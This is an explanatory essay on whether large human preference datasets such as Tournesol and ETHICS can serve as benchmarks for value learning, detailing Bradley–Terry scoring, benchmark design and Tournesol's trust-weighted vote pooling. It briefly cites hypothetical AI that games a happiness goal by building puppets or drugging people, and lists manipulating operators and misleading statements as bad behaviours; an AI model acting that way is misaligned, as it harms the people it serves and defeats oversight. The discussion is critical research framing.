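# Large Human Preference Datasets as Benchmarks for Value Learning

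## Value learning, preference judgements and benchmarks

Value learning tries to infer what people value from evidence such as their choices, comparisons or statements, so that an AI system can act on those values. Much of this evidence consists of value judgements, in which someone compares two chatbot answers, or two videos, and records which is better or more worth recommending. A preference dataset is a collection of such judgements.

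*Tournesol, YouTube and AI Risk* (Shimi, 2021), a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, suggested two uses for an unusually large, high-quality preference dataset. Researchers could build a benchmark on it, with a fixed task, dataset and score for comparing value-learning methods. They could also search it for a model of what experts recommend as valuable. Shimi had in mind Tournesol, a project that collects comparisons of YouTube videos, and described the result as a curated dataset. Curated here means that someone has selected and checked who judged, what they judged and how, whereas a platform's ordinary logs record whatever users clicked.

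### Why infer values instead of writing them down

The obvious alternative is for programmers to write the goal down. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) imagines a superintelligent machine told only to cure cancer. That instruction doesn't rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people to experiment on. In 2001, Bill Hibbard had suggested that engineers train a recogniser of happy faces and voices, then have a powerful system produce as much recognised happiness as possible. Soares objected that the best-scoring plan would be to build vast numbers of puppets that look happy to the recogniser. If engineers forbade puppets, the system might drug people, and if they also forbade drugs, it would move to another plan, because the goal would still contain nothing about what makes human happiness worth wanting. Hibbard later accepted this objection.

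Soares compared the problem to recognizing a cat in a video. Writing a rule for that by hand is nearly impossible, but people can label examples and train a system on them, and perhaps the same approach works for values. The idea was already a few years old, and the LessWrong wiki's entry on *Value Learning* traces it to Daniel Dewey. He proposed in 2011 that an artificial agent should start with a set of possible utility functions (rules that score every outcome by how good it is), assign each a probability based on what it has observed, and act on the weighted average.

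The hopeful argument for value learning, as Shah (2018) put it in *What is ambitious value learning?*, is that small errors in a written specification can have bad results, while machine learning is very good at using data to narrow down a huge space of hypotheses. Shah still doubted that anyone should aim for the ambitious version, a single explicit function that captures what humans care about. A commenter on the post worried that any method that infers values from data needs hand-written rules for interpreting the data, and that these rules can go wrong in the same way as a hand-written goal. This worry applies to smaller projects too.

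Inferring people's values from their behaviour is hard even in simple cases. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the can. People also have values that they never get a chance to show. De Font-Reaulx would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom, but has never had to act on that preference. He proposes inferring values from other values as well as from behaviour, since someone who wants to avoid the flu and believes that a vaccine helps will probably value the vaccine. In practice, a preference dataset can contain judgements only about the options that judges were shown, so any preferences beyond those have to be extrapolated.

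### From a comparison to a score

Comparisons are only one kind of evidence. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) also lists demonstrations and numerical ratings, and *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions texts and conversations with the people affected. Comparisons have become the standard for language models partly because judging a response is much easier than writing one. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training with human feedback, Lambert (2026) presents two chatbots' short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. Many people who could not write either poem can answer that, and there is no answer key to check them against.

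An annotator typically sees a prompt with two responses and marks a preference on the scale the interface provides. Anthropic's early scale had eight points and no tie option, so annotators had to favor one response, whereas Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing language models, allowed ties. Developers then usually discard the strength of the preference and label the preferred response "chosen" and the other "rejected". Each pair is one training example.

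A reward model, which developers train on such pairs, takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number as a score. Training adjusts the model until chosen responses tend to score higher than rejected ones. Developers can then train a second model to produce responses that score well, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The score combines many factors, and Lambert's list of them includes helpfulness, honesty, tone, length, taste, the annotator's culture and the interface they used.

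The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised in 1952. It gives each item a score, s, and makes the chance that people prefer one item to another depend only on the difference between the two scores:

P(a preferred to b) = 1/(1 + exp(−(s_a − s_b)))

Suppose video a has a score of 2 and video b a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that a wins 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%, of comparisons with b. Adding the same constant, such as 100, to every score leaves the difference and the prediction unchanged, so the scores have no natural zero, and a score of 2 does not by itself mean "good". *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual fix, a convention such as making all the scores sum to zero.

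Training a reward model uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from choices. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the penalty for each pair as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the annotator's choice. If a scores 2 and b scores 1, the penalty is about 0.31 if the annotator chose a and 1.31 if the annotator chose b. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the total penalty across all pairs.

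The Bradley–Terry model gives each item a single score, which limits the preferences it can represent. If a beats b 73% of the time and b beats c 73% of the time, the model has to predict that a beats c 88% of the time, whatever people actually prefer. If preferences run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, no set of scores can reproduce them. Fang and colleagues describe the restriction by counting free parameters. There are n(n−1)/2 pairs of n items, and each pair could have its own probability, but the model has only n−1 parameters to fit them with. For 100 videos, that is 99 parameters for 4,950 pairs. Having so few parameters is also why people use the model, since hardly any large dataset compares every pair of items.

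In its plain form, the model can score only items that somebody has compared. A reward model replaces the list of scores with a function of the content, so it can also score responses that nobody has judged. A test of value learning would mainly have to examine this generalization from judged to unjudged items.

### What turns a dataset into a benchmark

Hawks, von Laszewski and colleagues (2025), in *An MLCommons Scientific Benchmarks Ontology*, require a benchmark to have a stated task, a dataset with a fixed split into non-overlapping parts, a defined score, and a reference solution whose result serves as the baseline. It also needs enough documentation for others to reproduce that result. They found that many published benchmarks do not meet these requirements, often because the dataset has no concrete task or the metric is undefined.

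For value learning, the task might be to predict which of two videos a judge preferred. Most of the comparisons go into a training set, and the rest go into a test set that methods may not learn from. The natural score is held-out accuracy, the share of test comparisons that a method predicts correctly. Random guessing gets 50%, and an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model would be a stronger baseline.

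A reward model's accuracy on its training comparisons is a poor guide to its accuracy on new ones. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) trained reward models on scientists' ratings. A ranking of five items yields ten pairs, but six of them follow from the four neighbouring pairs. For example, if the first item beats the second and the second beats the third, the first beats the third. With these redundant pairs included, accuracy came near 90% in training but stayed below 60% on the test set. With only the neighbouring pairs, the best model reached about 61% on held-out judgements. Whether 61% is poor depends on the noise ceiling, the highest accuracy any method could reach given how often people disagree with each other and with themselves.

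Redundant pairs can also spoil a test set. If the training data includes preferences for a over b and b over c, correctly predicting a preference for a over c shows very little about a method. Holding out whole videos, or every judgement by certain people, makes the test harder and closer to what value learning is supposed to do.

Test results can mislead even when the test data are kept separate from the training data. Soares retells an old machine-learning parable about a program that learned to detect tanks hidden in woodland. It did extremely well on photographs withheld from training but failed on new ones. The photographs with tanks were taken on a cloudy day and those without on a sunny day, and the program had learned to measure brightness. Testing on the withheld photographs could not reveal this because they had the same flaw.

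Benchmarks have been more dependable for ranking methods. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in the textbook chapter *Datasets*, describe how Benjamin Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of two image-recognition benchmarks using the original procedure. Every model's accuracy fell, by the equivalent of about five years of progress, but models that did better on the old test also tended to do better on the new one. Hardt, in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, concludes that rankings are the main thing benchmarks offer. He adds that rankings are less stable when a benchmark combines many tasks into one ranking, where adding a weak model can change the order of the top models. We can't safely assume that rankings will be as stable for value judgements as they were for image recognition.

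### Three uses that people run together

The same preference dataset can serve three purposes, and an argument for one of them is easily mistaken for an argument for another.

A developer can train a model on a human preference dataset. The aim is then to build the best system the data allows.

A researcher can use a large preference dataset to compare value-learning methods, keeping the data and the score fixed while the method varies. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports such a comparison. On *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, a method that also used annotator agreement as a sign of preference strength scored 3.0 percentage points higher than plain Bradley–Terry training. It matched the plain method's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. The Netflix Prize, which ran from 2006 to 2009, is an older and much larger example. Netflix published roughly 100 million film ratings,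 kept about three million secret, and paid $1 million to the team that best predicted the secret ones. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan credit the contest with establishing the worth of matrix factorisation, a technique that researchers had already proposed for film recommendation in 1998. The dataset was a good test of methods even though, as they point out, such data is useless for directly training somebody else's recommender, whose users are not in it.

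An evaluator can use the judgements to grade a finished AI system, however it was built. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) did this with ETHICS, a dataset for testing how well language models predict widespread moral judgements about short scenarios. A good score does not show which learning method produced it, because finished systems also differ in size, data and many other ways. Once a developer has trained a system on a set of comparisons, those comparisons are no longer a fair test of that system.

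The subject here is the comparison of value-learning methods.

### Four positions and four questions

Supporters of a shared test, including Shimi, argue that a large curated dataset would let researchers compare value-learning methods on the same evidence. Tournesol's builders put the security of the data first, since an open platform will attract careless and hostile judgements along with honest ones. Others want datasets to record who disagreed and why, because a score pooled from many people's comparisons depends on the aggregation rule, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, and so is not a neutral measure of "human preference". Sceptics, whose case appears in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), doubt that preferences adequately represent values. In their view, a method could match every recorded judgement and still miss what people value.

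Are the recorded judgements sound enough to test against? Does a high score mean that a method has learned the value itself, or only something correlated with it? Does a high score predict how a system trained by that method will behave? Can the data be used to model what experts find valuable, where an expert is someone with demonstrated competence in the subject and not just a verified account?

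## The case for a large curated dataset as a shared test

Shimi gave AI safety researchers two reasons to care about Tournesol, one of which concerns benchmarks. The other came from Lê Nguyên Hoang, the project's main researcher, who thought YouTube's recommendation algorithm had a high probability of reaching the level of artificial general intelligence within about ten years. If so, Tournesol would be a direct attempt to align a dangerous system. Shimi thought this less likely than Hoang did, and one commenter doubted that YouTube could afford to run such a large model on advertising income.

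The benchmark argument holds even if YouTube's algorithm never becomes dangerous. Shimi wrote that Tournesol would produce a dataset "of a scale that is unheard of". Researchers could use it as a benchmark, to model expert recommendation, and to study how the errors and attacks in real data affect different alignment schemes. Shimi acknowledged that all of this depended on Tournesol attracting enough contributors.

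### What each use would take

If "scale" means the number of judgements, the claim was overstated. Sanketh Shetty's *YouTube Comedy Slam Preference Data* contains roughly 1.7 million votes on which of two YouTube videos is funnier. It has a fixed split, with the first 80% of votes for training and the last 20% for testing. But Shetty released the votes without user IDs, so each line holds only two video IDs and the word "left" or "right". Nobody can check whether the same person votes consistently, hold out all the votes of certain people, or give more weight to someone who knows comedy. Shimi's proposal would mainly add curation.

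To make a benchmark from Tournesol, someone would have to freeze a copy of its growing database. They would also have to decide whether methods should predict one contributor's judgments or a score pooled from many people, and on which of the project's quality criteria. If whole videos are held out for testing, the benchmark would need to include their titles, channels or transcripts. It would suit only value-learning methods that learn from comparisons, because it would have no demonstrations or conversations for other methods to train on.

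For the model of expert recommendation, Shimi suggested "microscope AI", which means training a model to predict something and then examining its internals to find out what it has learned. This requires experts and interpretability tools good enough to read the model. In 2021, students could have their judgements added to the database by signing in with a university email address.

Shimi made a more modest claim about errors and attacks, which was that a massive real dataset might help researchers choose realistic assumptions about bad data. But nobody labels the errors, so researchers can't tell whether a contributor who marks down a good video misclicked, lied, or just disagreed. They could partly address this by asking people to repeat some comparisons, or by adding fake attacks to the real data and measuring how far the scores move. Tournesol also let contributors rate their confidence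 in each judgement from zero to three stars. A team member suggested in the comments that the project might ask for a written explanation whenever someone chose three.

### The largest records of human choices

Companies already hold much larger records of human choices. Vendrov and Nixon, in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (2019), argued that work on recommender systems would also help to align advanced AI. A recommender system is software that narrows a huge number of items to a few for each user, as YouTube's homepage does. These systems, they wrote, "maintain the largest datasets of actual real-world human decisions". Researchers usually tested alignment methods on toy grid worlds and simulated robots. Vendrov and Nixon expected feedback from real users to reflect more complicated goals, such as getting fit or spending more time with friends. They also thought recommender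 systems would test robustness in a way no laboratory could match, because intelligence agencies and marketers constantly attack them.

A record of decisions is not yet a benchmark for values. Platforms mostly log clicks and viewing time, and Vendrov and Nixon themselves complained that such measures correlate only weakly with what users care about. They wanted recommenders to serve what people would want if they had more information and more time to think, which click logs don't record. Companies also own the logs, so outsiders can't run a shared test on them unless a company publishes some, as Netflix did for its prize. Tournesol asks people directly what deserves recommending, but collects far less data as a result.

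Someone who worked on Netflix's recommender replied to the post that they did not know what an "aligned" recommender was or how anyone would measure one. They thought people would surely prefer Netflix's suggestions to random ones, so the system was already aligned in that basic sense. Another commenter was not sure even of that, because they had tried to turn off YouTube's recommendations, which took up too much time. They proposed as a minimal standard that the user should be better off because the recommender exists. A third suggested surveying people about whether Netflix improves their lives and checking the answers against behaviour such as how long they let autoplay run.

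The Netflix employee had practical objections to asking users what they want. Users say they want uplifting documentaries and then watch reality crime shows, and only a small fraction of them ever rate anything. If serving users' stated preferences made more of them cancel, it would be unclear what to conclude about their true preferences.

This exchange makes a good case for a shared test, because without an agreed measure nobody can tell whether a change to a recommender is an improvement. Vendrov thought that the lack of research, including the lack of a good measure, held companies back more than their incentives did. He believed that if most companies had a robust, well-validated metric of how well they served users' values, they would optimise for it even if they lost some growth or revenue in the short term. His model was differential privacy, a mathematical standard for limiting what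 a data release reveals about any one person. He cited as evidence Twitter's call for research on measuring the health of its conversations and Facebook's decision to demote news. Those examples suggest that companies will look for such a metric and will sometimes change course without one, but neither shows a company adopting one and accepting lower growth or revenue as a result.

Before the metric could be called "well-validated", someone would also need to show that recommendations that score well on the recorded judgements leave users better off. Rohin Shah, in the same thread, doubted that people's retrospective judgements would be good enough for that.

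### ETHICS as an early example

ETHICS, the dataset of moral judgements, is already a benchmark of this general kind. Hendrycks and colleagues presented it at a machine-learning conference in 2021 and listed "value learning" and "human preferences" among its keywords. The dataset has more than 130,000 examples in five parts, each based on a tradition in ethics. The last column of the table gives the scores of ALBERT-xxlarge, the language model with the highest average score in 2021.

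| Part | What the model has to judge | Agreement required to keep an example | Random guessing | ALBERT-xxlarge, normal / hard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | Whether a reason for unequal treatment, or a claim about what someone deserves, is reasonable | 4 of 5 people | 6.3% | 59.9% / 38.2% |
| Deontology | Whether an excuse for refusing a request, or a supposed duty of a role, is reasonable | 4 of 5 | 6.3% | 64.1% / 37.2% |
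| Virtue ethics | Whether a character shows a given trait | 3 of 3 | 8.2% | 64.1% / 37.8% |
| Utilitarianism | Which of two scenarios is more pleasant | Majority of 7 | 50% | 81.9% / 67.4% |
| Commonsense morality | Whether the narrator clearly did something wrong | 4 of 5, or 95% of Reddit votes | 50% | 85.1% / 59.0% |

In one deontology example, someone asks a friend to walk the dog, and the model has to judge possible excuses. It should accept the excuse that the dog went out half an hour ago and reject the excuse that the neighbours don't walk theirs. Crowd workers who had passed a qualification test wrote most of the scenarios, and other workers then relabelled them. The longer commonsense stories came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues kept only posts with at least 100 votes.

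This curation selects for consensus. The team avoided divisive subjects such as mercy killing and threw out scenarios on which the workers disagreed. The workers were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain. When annotators in India relabelled the short commonsense test examples, their majority verdict matched 93.9% of the labels, and the team suspected that idioms and misunderstandings explained many of the mismatches. A high score on ETHICS therefore means that a model can predict judgements that nearly everyone in a fairly narrow population shares. The team also collected about 1,000 contentious stories, but models were poor at telling them from the clear-cut ones.

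Scoring is strict in justice and deontology, where a model gets credit only if it judges every example in a related group correctly. Each group has four examples, so random guessing earns credit about one time in sixteen. A model that was right 90% of the time on single examples, with independent errors, would score only about 66%. ALBERT-xxlarge averaged 71.0% across the five parts on the normal test and 47.9% on the hard test, which the team built from the examples that were hardest for two smaller models. GPT-3, given a few examples in its prompt and no further training, averaged 39.3% on the normal test and 32.3% on the hard test.

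The utilitarianism part comes closest to the test Shimi had in mind. Models learned to score scenarios from people's comparisons, using the same loss as a Bradley–Terry reward model. One of them, RoBERTa-large, ranked 79.5% of the normal test pairs correctly. That accuracy did not reveal that the model also scored winning $100,000 above winning $101,000, and the death of everyone on Earth above a severe car accident.

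Models have since improved a lot. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) tested a way of eliciting moral judgements from a model without human labels. The method raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 67% to 96% on commonsense morality. A larger model, Llama 3.1-70B, went from below 80% to 94% on justice and deontology, but only from 76% to 82% on utilitarianism. These figures probably count each example separately, so they can't be compared with the 2021 averages. But they show that ETHICS can test methods, since each model stayed the same and only the way of eliciting its answers changed.

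Models have more room to improve under the stricter scoring rule. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese counterpart to ETHICS, gives credit in justice, deontology and virtue ethics only when a model gets all the related examples right. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored above 90% on commonsense and utilitarianism but 44.5% on virtue ethics. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) ran ETHICS in six languages and found that Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.93 out of 1 in English and 0.13 in Hindi on one part, but did slightly better in Hindi than in English on another. This pattern looks more like trouble with translation or answer format than a gap in moral knowledge, and benchmark scores can fall for such reasons even when they are unrelated to values.

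None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which would presumably score higher. Researchers still use the dataset. *Decomposed Trust* (2025), for example, uses the dataset's short commonsense scenarios to examine the ethics of compressed language models. If a small open model can reach 96% on commonsense morality, that part of the dataset is no longer much use for telling a good method from a better one.

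### Judgements about more capable AI

The ETHICS dataset is about people in everyday situations. Quintin Pope objected in the post *Idea* that neither ETHICS nor the data OpenAI had used to train its reward model covered an AI with superhuman abilities. A reward model trained on such data would have to score plans unlike any its annotators had seen.

Pope proposed a dataset in which each entry describes a situation and several things a very capable AI might do, with a human ranking of them. Good behaviours would include asking people what they want, explaining a plan's consequences, and warning that an alignment technique might be failing. Bad behaviours would include making technically true but misleading statements, manipulating the operators, and killing everyone to fill the universe with crude imitations of very fulfilled humans. Researchers could train on the rankings or use them to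 test an alignment method.

Writing thousands of these entries would be dull, and most people who could do it already worked on alignment. Pope therefore suggested turning the work into a forum game, in which some players propose and rank the AI's actions and others narrate what happens next.

A commenter who worked on similar datasets at OpenAI liked the idea but would have organised it differently. They advised building tiny versions personally, switching early to paid labellers, expecting to rewrite the labellers' instructions many times, and collecting data that somebody wants to use immediately. Another commenter also preferred hired contractors to volunteers. The OpenAI commenter added that benchmarks help to forecast progress only if progress is fairly smooth. This matters because a dataset about superhuman systems is most useful if it gives some warning before they arrive.

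Another commenter replied that people who role-play a superintelligent AI still invent situations and responses from a very different distribution than the one a real system would face. A method could do well on held-out entries by the same writers and fail in a real system, much as the tank detector passed its test on withheld photographs. The same commenter thought that if researchers have to solve this generalisation problem anyway, a dataset of fairly mundane ethical text might serve just as well. That would strengthen the case for using Tournesol, whose judgements are all about ordinary videos, but the dataset's value would then depend on solving the generalisation problem, which collecting judgements doesn't do.

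### Has anyone tested methods on Tournesol?

In *Tournesol* (2021), the project's own paper, the Tournesol team hoped that describing its algorithm would "inspire further research into leveraging our data". A short search found no studies that compare value-learning methods on that data, though one may exist.

*Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025), by researchers connected with the project, studies a failure in which preferring one item to another can lower the preferred item's score. Suppose a model scores videos by their features, and video a has one unit of some feature while video b has two. A user prefers a, so the model lowers the weight on that feature. The score of b falls more than that of a, but both fall, and a can drop below a third video that lacks the feature. The team proved that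 some models that generalise to new items avoid this, including one whose only information about a video is its channel. In simulations with synthetic data, their approach was also more accurate than a standard Bradley–Terry-type model, especially when data was scarce.

Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, asked whether people should rate items one at a time or compare them. They simulated 100 items, assumed that a comparison takes eight times as much effort as a rating, and used the ratings to decide which items to compare. They measured the correlation between estimated and true scores, giving extra weight to the best items. In one setting with a large effort budget, the correlation was around 0.6 for ratings or comparisons alone and above 0.9 for a mixture. Most of the benefit of mixing remained when either kind got only a tenth of the budget and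 the other got the rest.

Simulation gave both teams a good way to test their methods, because they could choose the true scores and check whether a method recovered them. With real contributors, researchers can check only whether a method predicts the next verdict. But simulated judges follow the researchers' formulas. When the 2026 team gave its method a slightly wrong formula, the results hardly changed, but real contributors also misclick, change their minds and sometimes lie. How much this affects Tournesol's scores depends on whom the project lets in and how much weight it gives them.

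## The case for securing the data first: how Tournesol works

Shimi thought researchers could study the errors and attacks in Tournesol's data, while the project's builders see them as the main problem to solve. Their 2021 paper, *Tournesol*, argues that "any algorithm trained on uncontrolled data must not be trusted", because anyone who can add data can steer what the algorithm learns. Facebook removed 6 billion fake accounts in one year. Some training methods tolerate a minority of bad data, but none can protect a system when most of its data sources are malicious. The team concluded that safe algorithms need a large, secure dataset of human judgements. They knew of no such dataset, so they also concluded that no learning algorithm could yet be safe.

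That last step goes too far. Security is a matter of degree, and a method that tolerates some hostile data may do well on a dataset nobody controls if few people attack it. Secure data can also be wrong, since honest contributors may share a mistake. But the argument applies to benchmarks. If attackers supply part of the test set, a method scores higher if it predicts their judgements as well as everyone else's.

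### What contributors record

A contributor picks two YouTube videos and moves a slider towards the one that Tournesol should recommend more. The only question that everyone sees concerns the criterion "should be largely recommended". Contributors can also compare the videos on nine optional criteria:

- reliable and not misleading
- important and actionable
- engaging and thought-provoking
- encourages better habits
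- clear and pedagogical
- layman-friendly
- diversity and inclusion
- resilience to backfiring risks
- entertaining and relaxing

The project's wiki defines each of the ten criteria. For example, a reliable video should improve nearly every viewer's understanding of the world despite their biases. The team expected most contributors to skip the definitions and rely on the names. It called reliability, clarity and resilience to backfiring somewhat redundant in the early data, so a benchmark with all ten criteria would contain fewer than ten independent tests.

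VentureBeat's *Researchers turn to crowdsourcing for better YouTube recommendations* reports that contributors can't see how others voted while they compare videos, which should limit copying. Contributors can also choose to judge a video privately. Anyone can download the public comparisons, but private ones stay on Tournesol's server, where they still affect the scores. This option protects people who, say, recommend a video that criticises their government or employer, but a benchmark built from the public download would probably miss many judgements on sensitive subjects.

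### Why comparisons and not stars

The team worried that people would overuse the top and bottom of a rating scale, and that the same number of stars would mean different things to different people. If rigorous viewers rate a mathematics video and easy-going viewers rate a video on another subject, the mathematics video may look less reliable even if it is more reliable. In a comparison, the same person judges both videos. Comparisons can also separate two excellent videos that would both get five stars.

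Comparisons take more effort than ratings, however, because the contributor has to keep two videos in mind. In 2026 simulations, Fageot and colleagues found that combining ratings and comparisons can work better than using either alone. They treat a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item of middling quality. The model learns the item's quality from the data, so both kinds of judgement contribute to the same scores.

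When the simulated users chose items at random, ratings and comparisons took equal effort, and every item's score mattered equally, mixing the two made almost no difference, and comparisons alone did slightly better. Mixing helped when the best items mattered most, because low-effort ratings quickly showed which items were roughly good and comparisons then ranked the best ones. Recommending videos is a lot like this, since the order of the top few matters far more than that of the thousands nobody will see.

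### From accounts to votes

*Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) describes the software that has computed Tournesol's scores since September 2023. The software assigns trust to accounts, converts trust into voting rights, computes each user's scores, puts them on a common scale, pools them, and converts the result for display. The settings given here are those of September 2024.

An account starts with a trust of 1 if its owner confirms an email address at a domain where creating many accounts is hard, and with 0 otherwise. The World Health Organization's domain qualifies, but Proton Mail's doesn't, because anyone can open as many addresses there as they like. Users can also vouch for each other. Someone who vouches for n people gives each of them 0.8/(n + 5) of their own trust, and an account's total trust is capped at 1. A fully trusted user who vouches for one person gives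 them about 0.13, while one who vouches for a thousand gives each about 0.0008. Because of the 5 in the formula, vouching for a second or third person only slightly reduces what the first receives.

Vouched accounts can vouch for others, so trust spreads along chains. Hoang and colleagues proved that one user's vouches can add at most four times that user's own trust to the whole network. An attacker with one trusted account therefore cannot exceed this limit by creating more fake accounts.

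Weighting votes by trust alone would give most users no influence, since they have no qualifying address, and Tournesol's users wanted those people to count. Solidago therefore gives everyone who compares a video a minimum voting right on that video. It sets this minimum as high as possible while keeping the total of the extra votes within 2 plus 10% of the combined trust of everyone who compared the video. A private judgement counts half as much as a public one.

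Suppose 20 fully trusted users and 100 users with no trust publicly compare a video. The extra votes can total 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 4, so each untrusted user gets 0.04 of a vote, and the trusted users outvote them by 20 to 4. The protection is weakest for videos that few trusted people have compared. If only one has, the 100 untrusted users share 2.1 votes against that person's single vote.

### From a slider position to a score

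In 2021, Tournesol computed scores with a version of the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, which has no good way to use a slider. If a contributor left the slider in the middle to say that two videos were equally good, the effect was the same as not answering.

*Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) extends the model to answers of any strength. The designer first specifies how people would answer if two items were equally good. In the ordinary model, each item would win half the time, while in Tournesol's version every slider position would be equally likely. When one video has a higher score, the model makes answers in its favour exponentially more likely, with a larger increase for stronger answers.

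Let t be the first video's score minus the second's. Let r be the slider position, which now runs from −10 to 10, with negative numbers favouring the first video, and let R be the maximum, 10. The loss for one comparison, meaning the penalty that the software tries to make small, is then

ln(sinh(t)/t) + r·t/R

where sinh(t) is the hyperbolic sine, (exp(t) − exp(−t))/2. The first term grows as the two scores move apart in either direction, and the second falls as they move apart in the direction the contributor chose. The best gap balances the two.

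Take a half-strength preference for the first video, so r = −5 and r/R = −0.5. The loss is ln(sinh(t)/t) − 0.5t, which is smallest where its slope is zero:

coth(t) − 1/t = 0.5

Here coth is the hyperbolic cotangent, and the solution is t ≈ 1.8. With the slider in the middle, the best gap is 0, so a tie now pulls the two scores together. With the slider at the end, there is no best gap, because a larger one always fits the answer better. To keep scores from growing without limit, Solidago adds a penalty, or prior, of 0.01 times the sum of the squares of the user's scores. If a user made only one comparison, the gap would then be about 1.7 with the slider halfway to the end and 10 with the slider at the end, which is nearly six times as large.

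Solidago partly compensates by estimating each score's uncertainty and giving uncertain scores less influence when it pools them. Fageot and colleagues proved that any set of answers has exactly one best set of scores, so the result doesn't depend on where the computation starts. They also proved that one new comparison can change the scores by only a limited amount, which matters on a website where people often misclick.

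### Does preferring a video raise its score?

Someone who strengthens their preference for a video would expect its score to rise, or at least not to fall. The 2023 proofs show that the generalised Bradley–Terry model guarantees this property, called monotonicity, when a user strengthens an existing answer. Later work extended the guarantee to new answers with the slider at the end, but it doesn't cover every new answer. For example, if a user's earlier comparisons put two videos 5 points apart, the model predicts a slider position of about 8 in favour of the higher-scoring one. If the user answers 5, the gap shrinks, which makes sense because that answer implies a smaller difference than the earlier comparisons did.

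Monotonicity also affects the security of the data. Fageot and colleagues warned in 2025 that if an honest answer can hurt the video a user prefers, users may start giving tactical answers instead, as some voters do in elections. The generalised Bradley–Terry model avoids this but gives a score of zero to every video the user hasn't compared. With their channel-based model, the team tried to score those videos too while keeping the monotonicity guarantee.

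Language models lack this guarantee. In *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025) trained six small Llama models on the preference dataset UltraFeedback with direct preference optimisation. This method trains a language model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. They checked the scores after each training step and found that the chosen response's score sometimes fell and the rejected response's score sometimes rose.

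They then proved that a weaker guarantee does hold. Suppose training has reached a minimum of the loss, and someone adds a new comparison, with a very small weight ε, in which response y beats response z. The gap between their scores changes by approximately

ε · k · gᵀH⁻¹g

where k is a positive number, g describes how the gap responds to each of the model's parameters, and H describes how the loss curves around the minimum. If the loss curves upwards in every direction, gᵀH⁻¹g is positive for any g other than zero, so the gap widens. But the formula for the change in y's own score has a different vector in place of the first g, and that product can be negative. The score of y might fall from 5 to 4 while the score of z falls from 4 to 1.

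Bareilles and colleagues also found a condition under which y's own score can't fall. The condition involves a table with a row and a column for every possible response, and they thought it very unlikely to hold for a language model, which can give an enormous number of them.

A benchmark that scores methods by held-out accuracy could easily miss this problem. Accuracy depends only on which of two items has the higher score, so a method that orders them correctly gets full credit even if both scores have fallen. Such a drop would affect a recommender that, like Tournesol's, shows only videos above a fixed score. A benchmark could catch the problem by adding a comparison to the training data, retraining the method, and checking whether the preferred item has a lower score or now ranks below items that nobody mentioned.

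### One scale for everyone

Contributors use the slider differently. In 2021 the team showed ratings from two people who had rated similar videos. One stayed near the middle, while the other often went to the extremes. Before pooling contributors' scores, the Solidago software looks for pairs of videos that two contributors have both scored clearly differently. If the gap between the videos is 1 for the first contributor and 3 for the second, this suggests multiplying the first contributor's scores by three. Solidago combines many such estimates, limiting the effect of outliers, and then shifts each contributor's scores up or down to match the others.

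Most users have made too few comparisons for this to work well, and comparing every user with every other user would be too slow on Tournesol's server, which had four processor cores. Solidago therefore takes the 100 users who have compared the most videos, among those with a trust of at least 0.1, and fits everyone else's scores to their scale. These 100 users get no extra votes, but they have more influence than others on what a given score means.

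The scale also needs a zero point. Videos that nobody has compared get a score of zero, and people mostly compare videos they think are good. If the average compared video also scored zero, it would rank no higher than a random upload. Solidago therefore shifts the scores so that about 15% of the compared videos fall below zero, which assumes that 15% of them are worse than a random YouTube video. The team chose this figure without measuring it, because it spread the scores out well.

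### Pooling, and the limit on one person's influence

The pooled score for a video starts at zero, and each user's score pulls it up or down. A user with a full vote can move it by at most 0.1, however extreme their own score is. Solidago then converts the pooled score x to a number between −100 and 100 for display:

100x/√(1 + x²)

One person can therefore move a video's score from 0 to about 10 at most, and two people can move it to 19.6. Tournesol recommends only videos that score at least 20, so getting a video recommended takes at least three contributors. Untrusted accounts can't do this alone, however many there are, because they share at most 2 votes on a video that no trusted user has compared. If one fully trusted user joins them, the total rises to 3.1 votes, and the limit no longer rules out a recommendation.

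This limit applies only to the pooling. A user can also affect other people's voting rights by vouching for them, and the 100 most active trusted users affect everyone's scale. Hoang and colleagues acknowledged that they had no security guarantee for the whole process.

Tournesol pools users' scores by taking the 20% quantile, the value with 20% of the votes below it and 80% above, rather than the average or median. Under this rule, a video does well if few people dislike it, even if nobody loves it. Suppose ten users with equal votes score two videos. All ten give the first video a 1. Six give the second a 3 and the other four give it −1. The second video has the higher average, 1.4, and the higher median, 3. But its 20% quantile is −1, because more than a fifth of the users scored it that low, so the first video ranks higher. This example ignores the pull towards zero, which shrinks both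 scores.

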